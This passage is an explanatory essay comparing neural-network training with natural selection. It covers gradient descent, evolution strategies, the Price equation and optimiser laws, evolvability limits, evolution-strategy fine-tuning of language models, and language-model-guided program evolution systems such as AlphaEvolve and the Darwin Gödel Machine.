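Broad uses of the word can also mislead people who never build anything. Lanier complained that evolutionary explanations are usually stories, which are easy to embellish, so a writer can use one to support almost any position. Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, studies such stories in evolutionary computing, in artificial life (which simulates living things) and in writing on existential risk. Some authors use a method from evolution to design programs. Others go further and describe AI as a non-human species that faces the same pressures as organisms. Nugen argues that this language makes AI systems seem like separate, autonomous individuals and can misinform the public about both AI and biology. She recommends that researchers think harder about the limits of the comparison and work with people from other disciplines to correct misunderstandings.

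Her criticism is about how people describe AI, so it doesn't count against Hillis's sorters or any other method that works. The philosopher of science Reydon argues that researchers who use evolutionary theory in other fields don't simply apply a standard version of it. Erden, for example, compares today's large neural networks to the evolutionary theory of the mid-twentieth century and hopes that later work on how embryos develop will suggest better designs. An engineer could use an idea from embryology without believing that AI evolves.

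*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an example of how little the evolutionary metaphor may contribute. It describes the "speciation" of AI systems that different countries control, but acknowledges that biological evolution is undirected, while people develop technology deliberately and choose what to fund. It also claims that its mathematics holds independently of the metaphor. If so, readers can test its predictions without thinking of AI systems as species.

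## Whether training a neural network is a form of selection

Most neural networks are trained without the competition between variants that occurs in natural selection. The programmer keeps one set of parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly each connection acts, and a calculation adjusts all of them slightly at every step. Yet a population evolving by natural selection can follow the same path as a network in training, and its average changes according to an equation of the same form. Some researchers conclude that learning and natural selection are special cases of one process.

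### Gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error, such as the gap between the network's answers and the right ones, averaged over many examples. For each parameter, gradient descent calculates how quickly the error would rise if the parameter increased slightly, then moves the parameter the opposite way:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate is a small number that the programmer chooses.

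The spring in the earlier example stretches by 2, 4 and 7 centimetres under weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms. A simple model could predict *a* centimetres of stretch per kilogram. Its total squared error is (a − 2)² + (2a − 4)² + (3a − 7)², and the slope of this error is 28a − 62. If *a* starts at 1, the slope is −34, so a learning rate of 0.01 raises *a* to 1.34. The next two steps take it to 1.58 and 1.76, and it gradually approaches the best value, about 2.21. The method keeps only one value of *a* at a time and never compares it with another value.

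A large network has billions of parameters. Backpropagation finds the slope for every parameter by working backwards through the layers, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Programmers usually save time by calculating the slopes from a small random batch of examples. This makes the steps slightly erratic, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, compare the error surface to a simple fitness landscape, though a network moves downhill towards low error while a population climbs towards high fitness.

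### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy tries random changes instead of calculating slopes. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), the original 1965 version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. This is the simplest form of blind variation and selective retention.

Modern versions learn from bad variants as well as good ones. The basic method that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* repeats four steps:

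1. Make N copies of the model and add a little random noise to every parameter in each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task, then subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that below-average copies get negative scores.
3. Multiply each copy's noise by its score and average the results.
4. Move the original model by a small multiple of that average, and discard the copies.

In the spring example, two copies are enough to find the slope. If *a* is 1, copies with values of 1.1 and 0.9 have errors of 17.74 and 24.54. The error falls by 6.8 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is −34, matching the calculated slope. With many parameters and random noise, the estimate is only approximate.

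Because the adjusted scores average zero, step 3 calculates the covariance between the noise and the scores. Apart from scale, this is the selection term of the Price equation. The model moves to where the next generation's average would be if higher-scoring copies left more offspring. But the copies leave no offspring, and the algorithm discards all of them, including the best, at the end of the round.

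### From the Price equation to a gradient step

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank derives a general link between selection and gradient methods. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts with the selection term, Cov(w, z), and fits a straight line to the population's fitness:

w = constant + f × z + remainder

Here f is the slope of the line, and the remainder is whatever part of fitness the line doesn't capture. The constant doesn't vary and the remainder is uncorrelated with the trait, so neither contributes to the covariance. That leaves:

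Cov(w, z) = f × Var(z)

Selection therefore changes the average trait by its variance times the slope of fitness. For several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix M, a table of how much each trait varies and how each pair varies together. There is one slope for each trait, and the change is M times the list of slopes:

change in the mean due to selection = M f

Biologists call this the Lande equation. When the population clusters tightly around its average, f becomes the slope of log fitness at that average. The equation then has the same form as a preconditioned gradient step, in which an optimiser multiplies the slopes by a matrix that lengthens the step in some directions and shortens it in others. In plain gradient descent, the matrix multiplies every slope by the learning rate.

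Suppose a population has two traits, x and y, and log fitness is −(x² + 4y²)/2. The peak is at (0, 0). At the point (1, 1), the slopes are −1 for x and −4 for y. The change then depends on how the population varies:

| Variance in x | Variance in y | Covariance | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.3 | −0.45 |
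| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With equal variances of 0.1, the population moves exactly as a gradient method with a learning rate of 0.1 would. If all individuals have the same y, y doesn't move, however strongly selection would favour a change. If the two traits vary together, selection on y also changes x, much as one growth signal changes all of an animal's legs in Watson's example. In the last row, the population moves straight towards the peak because it varies most in the direction where fitness curves least. The matrix in Newton's method, an optimisation technique, follows the same principle.

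These figures are accurate only for small variances. For a bell-shaped population with a variance of 0.1 in each trait, the exact changes would be about −0.09 and −0.29. Selection would also reduce the variance in y from 0.1 to about 0.07 until mutation restored it.

Frank's full law adds random noise to M f, along with a term he calls bias, which covers effects such as momentum, the tendency of some optimisers to keep moving in the direction of earlier steps. By choosing the terms differently, he can describe natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. The law also covers CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns its covariance matrix from its best samples.

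### The same change from different causes

Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". He also shows that M, f and the other terms are enough to calculate a step, so the law applies equally to a population's average and to a single set of parameters. That makes the law very general, but it also means a process can fit it without containing a population.

The Price equation puts the same change in different terms for a population and a single network. In the first row of the table, the population moves from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.6) because some variants left more copies than others, so the whole change is in the selection term. A single network with a learning rate of 0.1 makes the same move, but a calculation produced the improvement. The whole change is therefore in the transmission term, as it was for the engineer who thickened a beam.

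If every member of the population had the same y, the population couldn't adapt in that direction until a mutation arose, whereas the network can change y at once, even though no variant with a different y has ever existed.

The mathematics shared by evolution and training can still be useful when both involve a population of variants. Suppose one peak has a height of 10 and a curvature of 100, while another has a height of 9 and a curvature of 1. Variants scattered around a peak fall below its height by, on average, half the curvature times their variance. With a variance of 0.04, the first population averages 8 and the second 8.98, so the lower, flatter peak wins. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues found this "survival of the flattest" in digital organisms with high mutation rates. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues found that an evolution strategy produced networks that coped better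 with changes to their parameters than networks trained by estimating the slope at a single point. In both cases, selection acted on the performance of a whole neighbourhood of variants.

### Optimisers as simulations of evolution

Frank's law can classify almost any optimiser, but it doesn't show whether an evolving population could behave like that optimiser. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer raises this objection and tries to answer the question in *Direct From Darwin* (2026). The paper begins with an asexual population in which fitter individuals leave more offspring and every offspring has small, blind mutations. If a group within the population forms a narrow bell curve, selection moves the group's average by its variance times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as the learning rate.

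Mutation makes the group wider in every generation, and eventually one slope no longer describes the ground it covers. Grimmer therefore follows a narrower subgroup picked at random. Its average will differ by chance from the average of the whole group, which amounts to genetic drift. To a good approximation, the amount of drift is:

noise variance = mutation variance − change in learning rate

For example, if mutation adds a variance of 0.01 per generation and the learning rate falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the noise must have a variance of 0.03. The learning rate can't rise by more than 0.01 in a generation, because mutation is the only source of new variation.

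Grimmer proves that with this noise, stochastic gradient descent and many approximations to Newton's method faithfully simulate evolution, as long as the population's variance stays small. Adam does not, because its momentum can carry it across flat ground, where all variants are equally fit and selection can't move the population. Grimmer alters Adam so that its earlier steps increase the variance in their direction. The population then responds more strongly to selection in that direction but doesn't move on momentum alone. Like the original, the altered version can climb a narrow, curving ridge that plain gradient methods climb very slowly.

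As Adam shows, an optimiser can fit Frank's law and still do something that selection cannot. Grimmer's proof shows that a suitable population would move in the same way as certain optimisers with added noise, not that ordinary training is evolution. The simulation follows only the average and variance of an imagined group and calculates the slope directly, so it never creates individuals or counts their offspring. This gives biologists a tool that needs little computation, which is Grimmer's aim. He calls the Price equation "tautological", so he doesn't rest his case on it alone.

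Random trials can also produce something close to gradient descent without an imagined population. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that this happens if a program makes small random changes to a network and accepts or rejects each one according to its effect on the error. The program is more likely to accept helpful changes, so on average the network changes in a direction that reduces the error. This process selects among real variants, whereas backpropagation can follow the same path without producing any.

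### Selection without a population

Training can also count as selection if selection doesn't require a population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes three conditions that a single system can meet: its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Natural selection is one example. Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as another, because parameters usually change quickly when they are far from a good solution, where the loss is steep, and barely move when they are close to one.

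Arthur recognises the objection that the slope biases the changes towards lower error. He replies that selective breeding also controls the variation among offspring, yet meets Lewontin's conditions. The comparison is weak because a pigeon breeder biases the next generation by choosing its parents, so the bias comes from selection and the mutations are still blind. If the breeder stopped choosing, the improvement would stop. Gradient descent calculates which change should help before making it, and has no rejected variants.

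Persistence is also a poor measure of success. On flat ground like Minsky's, a network that performs badly can last as long as one that performs well. Arthur defines an adaptation as anything that makes a state more persistent, so getting stuck would count as one. A marble rattling around in a bowl also seems to meet his three conditions, since its position varies, it stays longest near the bottom, and it never moves far at once. Arthur includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas and doesn't claim that they undergo natural selection. His category may help biologists who study ecosystems, but it is too broad to settle what produces adaptation in a network.

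### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a form of learning and asked what it can learn. In his theory of evolvability, published in 2009, a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions, such as which proteins to make in which circumstances. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants. Selection depends only on how well each mutant performs on average, and it favours those that do noticeably better. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal rule without an enormous number of mutants or generations.

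Valiant proved that every evolvable class can also be learned from examples, but some learnable classes can't evolve. The standard example is parity. Suppose a lamp has 50 switches and lights up when an odd number of the switches in some unknown set are on. When the switches are flipped at random, every wrong guess about the set predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time. A guess with one switch wrong scores no better than a guess with twenty wrong, so selection has no partial success to build on in searching about a million billion possible sets.

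A learner who can examine individual settings does much better. Each setting, together with the state of the lamp, gives an equation about which switches count. About 60 random settings are nearly always enough to solve the equations.

In 2008, Vitaly Feldman showed that evolution in Valiant's model can learn exactly what a learner could find out by asking only how closely proposed rules agree, on average, with the right answers. He showed how to turn any efficient learning method of that kind into a scheme of mutations that evolves the same rules, which makes evolution more capable than it might look. The result still limits universal Darwinism because evolution, though always a form of learning in this model, cannot do every kind of learning.

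Gradient descent has a similar weakness. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that for parity problems, the slope of the average error contains almost no information about which switches count. So networks trained in the usual way also tend to fail when there are many switches. This shared limitation is better evidence of a real similarity than a shared equation, because we can use it to predict where both methods will fail. But it comes from their reliance on averages, and a method can have it without containing a population.

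### What random trials cost

A score is a single number, however many parameters have changed. In a model with d parameters, N random directions capture on average only N/d of the squared length of the gradient, which lists the slope for each parameter. For 30 copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that is one part in 50 million. Backpropagation finds all 1.5 billion slopes with the work of a few runs. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Anirudh Vemula and colleagues, in which the work of searching directly over parameters grows with the square of their number, so doubling the size of the model would quadruple it.

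Evolution strategies have some advantages in return. They only need to run the model and score it, whereas backpropagation has to store intermediate results and needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters. Machines working in parallel can also recreate each other's random parameter changes from a short number called a seed, so they need to exchange little more than scores.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made very large populations practical by simplifying the noise. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of parameters, its method can build the noise from 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The method trained models with billions of parameters about a hundred times faster than a straightforward evolution strategy with a large population.

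They used it to train a small language model from scratch, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population gave an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a different kind of network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation. A population of two did much worse. Random trials can therefore train a network from scratch, but the evolution strategy needed about 180 times as much computing as backpropagation, which would usually rule it out.

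Sarkar and colleagues also proved that in large networks, the average step of an evolution strategy approaches the gradient if the noise is small enough. The noise in each parameter has to shrink faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters, because small changes to many parameters add up. In a model with a billion parameters, noise of 0.01 in each one moves the copy a total distance of about 316. That far away, the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to how the copies will score. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) finds that with the simplified noise, the average step is a distorted version of the gradient and can even push a model away from a local optimum.

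### Fine-tuning language models

Given those drawbacks, few researchers expected evolution strategies to work on large language models. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless used one to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters, that is, to train them further on a particular task. They needed only 30 copies of the model per step. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that people had long assumed thousands were necessary.

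Qiu and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with standard reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, on a puzzle called Countdown. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. GRPO has a model produce several answers to each question, then uses gradients to make the above-average answers more likely, much as Cross's learning rule does with an animal's acts. Both methods involve random variation, but GRPO varies the answers and calculates how to change the parameters, whereas an evolution strategy varies the parameters themselves.

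The evolution strategy won on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, then repeated the comparison on two smaller models, using the same evolution strategy with a population of 30, and found the opposite. The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved after training:

| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategy | GRPO (best result) |
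|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 66.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 61.2 | 51.3 |

GRPO did far better on the same small models in the second experiment, so the first may have underestimated it. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the software, settings or tests could explain the disagreement. They also ran tests on three sets of mathematics problems, where GRPO was ahead in five of six comparisons, usually by a few percentage points.

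Sarkar and colleagues reported better results for evolution. Given the same hardware and time, their method brought a different 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35 percent on Countdown, against 23 percent for GRPO, partly because it could produce 1,024 answers at once on a single processor, while GRPO only had enough memory for 64. Their method also raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 7 to 33 percent on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. So evolution strategies can compete with a gradient method at fine-tuning, but which performs better depends on the setup.

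### Why so few copies can be enough

Such small populations seem to succeed because of what the model has already learned. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that during fine-tuning, the error surface curves strongly in only a few directions, so noise in the others does little harm to the task. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* cites similar work suggesting that many directions around a large pretrained model lead to improvement. Earlier training by gradient descent brought the model to that favourable starting point. Lenat's crude edits in EURISKO likewise depended on a good representation.

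Even 30 copies may be more than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) attribute much of the apparent need for so many to how researchers adjust the scores. With two copies, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread turns any two different scores into +1 and −1, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. When Cho and Han left out this adjustment, a population of two improved several models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They don't claim that two is always enough. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, both copies may get the same score, which doesn't show how to change the model.

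Evolution strategies with small populations may damage a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense. With the evolution strategy, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the model's parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95 percent of the parameters almost unchanged.

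When 30 copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters are each changed in a random direction, nearly all of the resulting training step is noise unrelated to the task. This noise resembles genetic drift, and it can gradually damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Natural selection doesn't protect unused abilities either, as in Arthur's example of cave fish that lost their sight.

### When every variant is worse than its parent

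*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* raises doubt about whether these methods select better variants. It reports three training runs, two with language models of 7 billion parameters and one with a small image classifier. For nearly all of each run, the altered copies performed worse than the model they came from, yet that model kept improving.

The earlier fitness formula shows how this can happen. Suppose y is 0, so log fitness is −x²/2, and the parent has x = 0.1 and log fitness of −0.005. Two copies with noise of +0.3 and −0.3 have x = 0.4 and x = −0.2, with log fitness of −0.08 and −0.02. Both are worse than the parent, but the second is better than the first, so the parent moves in the second copy's direction, towards the peak at 0. The 1965 method would have rejected both copies and left the parent where it was.

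The covariance between noise and score still produces the improvement, so this is selection in the Price equation's broad sense. But there is no selective retention, because the method discards every copy after using it to measure the slope. The variation is blind and the improvement accumulates, but each version of the parent inherits only from the previous version.

Other methods do let successful models reproduce. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes populations of 8 and 16 language models that train on reasoning puzzles. As in DeepMind's capture-the-flag system, the process replaces some members during training and mutates their settings. The population of 16 tried 363 different settings and its best member scored 81.0 percent on the final test, compared with 205 settings and 79.4 percent for the population of 8. A successful model can pass on what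 it has learned to another member, which none of the copies in Qiu's experiments could do.

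## Programs that evolve with a language model proposing the changes

Random changes break nearly any long program. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human code, so when they try to improve a program, the new version often runs and sometimes works better. Since 2022, researchers have replaced random mutation with language models and kept the rest of the evolutionary loop. In the 1970s, Lenat had wanted knowledge to guide mutation, but he expected it to consist of explicit rules.

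These systems are easier to study than a brain or a scientific community. The computer records every program with its parent and score, and researchers can remove one part of the loop to see what difference it makes.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) evolved a single short function inside a program that people had written. One of its problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, in which no three points lie on a line. The evolved function gave every point a priority, and the fixed part of the program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points. The largest previously known had 496.

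In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the method from one function to whole programs. The computer scientist Ernest Davis says the basic idea is the same, and counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen for AlphaEvolve. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* adds that AlphaEvolve can work on much larger pieces of code.

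A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any attempt. The system then repeats a cycle that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) sets out in detail:

1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent, often with a few other programs for comparison.
2. The system writes a prompt containing the task, these programs and their scores.
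3. A language model replies with its reasoning and a list of edits, each giving a piece of the parent's code and the code to replace it with.
4. The system applies the edits to a copy of the parent, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, which ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some when it is full.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that "mimics natural selection", and in most respects it does. A new program inherits nearly all of its parent's text, better programs tend to have more descendants, and improvements accumulate. But the edits aren't blind, because the prompt includes the program's purpose and how well the parent did.

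### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so Strassen's method can be used once on the arrangement and again to multiply the blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

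The saving grows with matrix size, because each entry can itself be a block. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six nested rounds of the 4-by-4 method, which uses 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12 percent fewer.

AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for matrix multiplication methods. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that users ask for such a program, and that the first version can be an ordinary gradient descent optimiser. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the optimiser in 15 mutations, changing its starting values, measure of error and settings. So gradient descent found each multiplication method, and selection acted on the programs that ran it. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and improved on it for 14.

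On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. For example, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Its faster code for matrix multiplication shortened the training of Google's Gemini models, which write AlphaEvolve's edits, by 1 percent.

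Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers in December 2025. By the following May, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to design Google's AI chips. It had also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent.

Researchers elsewhere have released free systems of the same kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. A more ambitious one, EvoX, changes its own search strategy when progress stalls. A language model uses a record of how earlier strategies performed to rewrite the rules for choosing parents and for what kind of edit to request. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system beat the others on most of nearly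 200 tasks. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of the other free systems. The gains were tiny on a much-studied circle-packing problem, where the best human score was 2.634, AlphaEvolve's was 2.635 and EvoX's was 2.636.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, applies the loop to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which is tested on real programming problems and kept in an archive as a possible parent of later versions. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but it relies on tests instead of proofs.

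The first agent solved 20 percent of the problems, and its best descendant solved 50 percent. The language model stayed the same throughout. The improvements were in the code around it, such as better tools for editing files and a step that compares several attempted solutions.

Each agent produces the next mutations by editing its own code, so an agent that becomes better at programming may make better edits. A mutation in a bacterium can change how often its descendants mutate, but it doesn't make their mutations more useful. When Zhang, Clune and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, progress was slower. It was also slower when each new agent had to descend from the latest one instead of one chosen from the archive. Both self-improvement and a choice of parents therefore seem to have helped.

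### Would repeated sampling do as well?

If a language model can already write a good program, asking it many times and keeping the best answer might be enough. That would be generate and test without inheritance, and the evolutionary part of these systems would add nothing.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tested this with a free system from the company Sakana AI. The task was to write a program that places 26 circles in a square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result after trying only 150 programs. Lange and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing what to edit:

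- Random search always edited the initial program and used no feedback, so it amounted to repeated sampling.
- Hill climbing always edited the best program so far.
- Weighted sampling favoured programs with high scores, but also those with few offspring.

Random search did worst. Hill climbing improved quickly and then stopped, as expected of a method that can get stuck at a local maximum. Weighted sampling kept improving and did best.

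In weighted sampling, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

s / (1 + number of offspring)

where s rises from 0 to 1 as the program's score rises, and equals 0.5 for a program with the median score. Suppose an excellent program has an s of 0.9 and eight offspring. Its weight is 0.9/9, or 0.1. A median program with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is five times as likely to be the next parent. Every offspring reduces a program's chance of having more, so the rule deliberately weakens selection to keep the search from concentrating on one lineage.

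Starting from earlier successes helped ShinkaEvolve, but part of the advantage may have come from feedback. A model that edits a later program also gets that program's score and can reason about it, whereas random search in ShinkaEvolve had neither the later programs nor their scores. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the model the scores of earlier attempts while still making it edit the original program.

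### A genetic algorithm that beat the language model

The opposite test keeps selection and replaces the language model with blind mutation. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, ran this test while looking for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Such a code spreads the information in a few "logical" qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) over many physical ones. Its distance is the smallest number of physical qubits in which errors could change the stored information undetected. A good code has a large distance and many logical qubits for its size.

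Language models edited a program of about 300 lines that produces candidate codes of any size, so each edit could express a general pattern, as FunSearch's priority functions did. The project found 465 distinct codes in about 140 hours, for about $400 in model fees.

For the comparison, a genetic algorithm worked on programs of the same kind. It made random changes such as altering a number or duplicating, deleting or reordering a block of code. These changes kept the programs grammatical, like the swapped branches in Koza's genetic programming. Cruz-Benito and colleagues took the largest number of logical qubits that each method had found at eight grid shapes and added them up:

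| Method | Evaluations | Total logical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm working directly on codes | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm working on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first run | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language models, third run | 49,699 | 704 |

By this measure, the genetic algorithm that edited programs by blind mutation won easily. The maximum at each shape is half the number of physical qubits, so the highest possible total is 1,080. The algorithm came within 4 percent of that.

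But its codes were useless for correcting errors, because all of them had a distance of 2 or less. A code with a distance of 2 can detect a single error but can't correct it. Researchers often rate these codes by kd²/n, where k is the number of logical qubits, d the distance and n the number of physical qubits. If k is half of n and d is 2, the rating is 2, whatever the size. The language models found a code that can correct errors, with 16 logical qubits, 288 physical qubits and a distance of 12. Its rating is 8, lower than the 13.5 of an already known code of the same size.

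The two methods were scored differently, so the experiment doesn't show that the language models understood what a good code is and the genetic algorithm didn't. The genetic algorithm's score counted only logical qubits, so it didn't reward distance. The language models' score included an estimate of distance, but the estimate was poor, sometimes twelve times too high, and their search settled at first on a family of codes whose distance is always 2. Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against strong conclusions for these reasons, and because the two methods had very different numbers of evaluations. A fair test would give both methods the same number of evaluations and a score based on the true distance.

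The best program of the first run was five edits away from the original. In the last edit, the model identified that the code with the most logical qubits treated its two variables separately, and wrote a new strategy that did so throughout, which raised the score by 40 percent. A random change to a number or a block could hardly have produced this strategy in one step. The edit resembles EURISKO's revision of a failed heuristic, because the model based the change on a particular result.

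Yet the codes from this strategy never had a distance above 4, so the model had found a clever way to produce the same kind of useless code. The strategy matches a construction that mathematicians had already published. The prompt didn't mention it, but the model may well have learned it in training. Another edit in the same run tailored the program too closely to one successful code, and the program's score fell by 4 percent.

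### What happens without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had language models edit small programs that steer an agent around a grid, in chains of 300 successive edits, and accepted every valid edit, whether or not it improved the program. They counted the distinct programs and also the distinct program structures, which leave out details such as whether the agent turns left or right. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard to the right, stop, otherwise turn right".

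The experiment used 50 wordings of the request on each of three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. In 87 percent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures. Random mutation, which replaced part of the program with newly generated code, produced about 143 structures per chain. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The number of different program structures depended on the wording of the request. Asking the model to "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 structures in 300 edits, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. The number also varied between models. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained only six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225 structures.

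These edits were blind in one sense, because they had no score to improve. They were also heavily biased towards a few structures. This bias matters in a full evolutionary system because selection can act only on the variants proposed. That helps explain why ShinkaEvolve improved substantially when Lange and colleagues made it reject near-copies of existing programs without running them.

But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Each prompt contained only the current program, so the model had no record of the programs it had already written. AlphaEvolve's prompts, by contrast, include scores and change as its database fills. The experiment also used a programming language with few commands, which may encourage repetition, although random mutation produced plenty of variety in the same language.

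### Refinement or novelty

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the models with the most varied ideas were not the best at this work, even if repetition is a danger. They ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning a short route through 60 cities and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each run had 30 generations of ten edits, and all runs on a task began with the same population.

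They first measured how well each model did without evolution by taking the best of 12 answers. This score predicted the final result fairly well, but models with almost equal scores often ended with very different results. On the 60-city route, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started with about the same score. Gemini then improved steadily by working on similar routes, while Mistral kept producing very different routes and made little progress.

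Novelty had almost no relation to success. The best predictor was how often a run beat its own previous record, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the models' initial ability did. But this is partly true by definition. All runs on a task started from the same point, and the final score is the starting score plus the improvements, so a run with many improvements will usually finish higher.

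Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this circularity in another experiment. They paired models that had similar initial ability but differed in how often their edits improved on the parent. As they gave the weaker editor a larger share of the changes, results on the route and packing tasks became sharply worse. They acknowledge that the two models may have differed in other ways. Most of the models were old by late 2026, so the ranking of particular models matters less than the pattern.

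The results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues found that novelty helped when the search stayed close to good solutions. A model that keeps proposing the same few structures regardless of their score is not staying close to good solutions.

In the Price equation, a language model that proposes good edits raises the transmission term, which was negative for the antibodies of B cells. If its edits often improve on the parent program, less of the improvement has to come from selection. The average edit may still not be an improvement, because a few programs that fail completely can outweigh many small gains.

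### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity in a finite time, meaning that some quantity such as speed becomes infinite. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had produced a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

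*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a theoretical comparison of how fast different kinds of evolution adapt, summarises OpenAI's account of the search. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time, trying different formulations of the problem, sharing what they found, and building on promising results. They reached a solution in about 88 hours, then took another 17 to write it in the proof-checking language Lean and verify it. The first stage amounts to about 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

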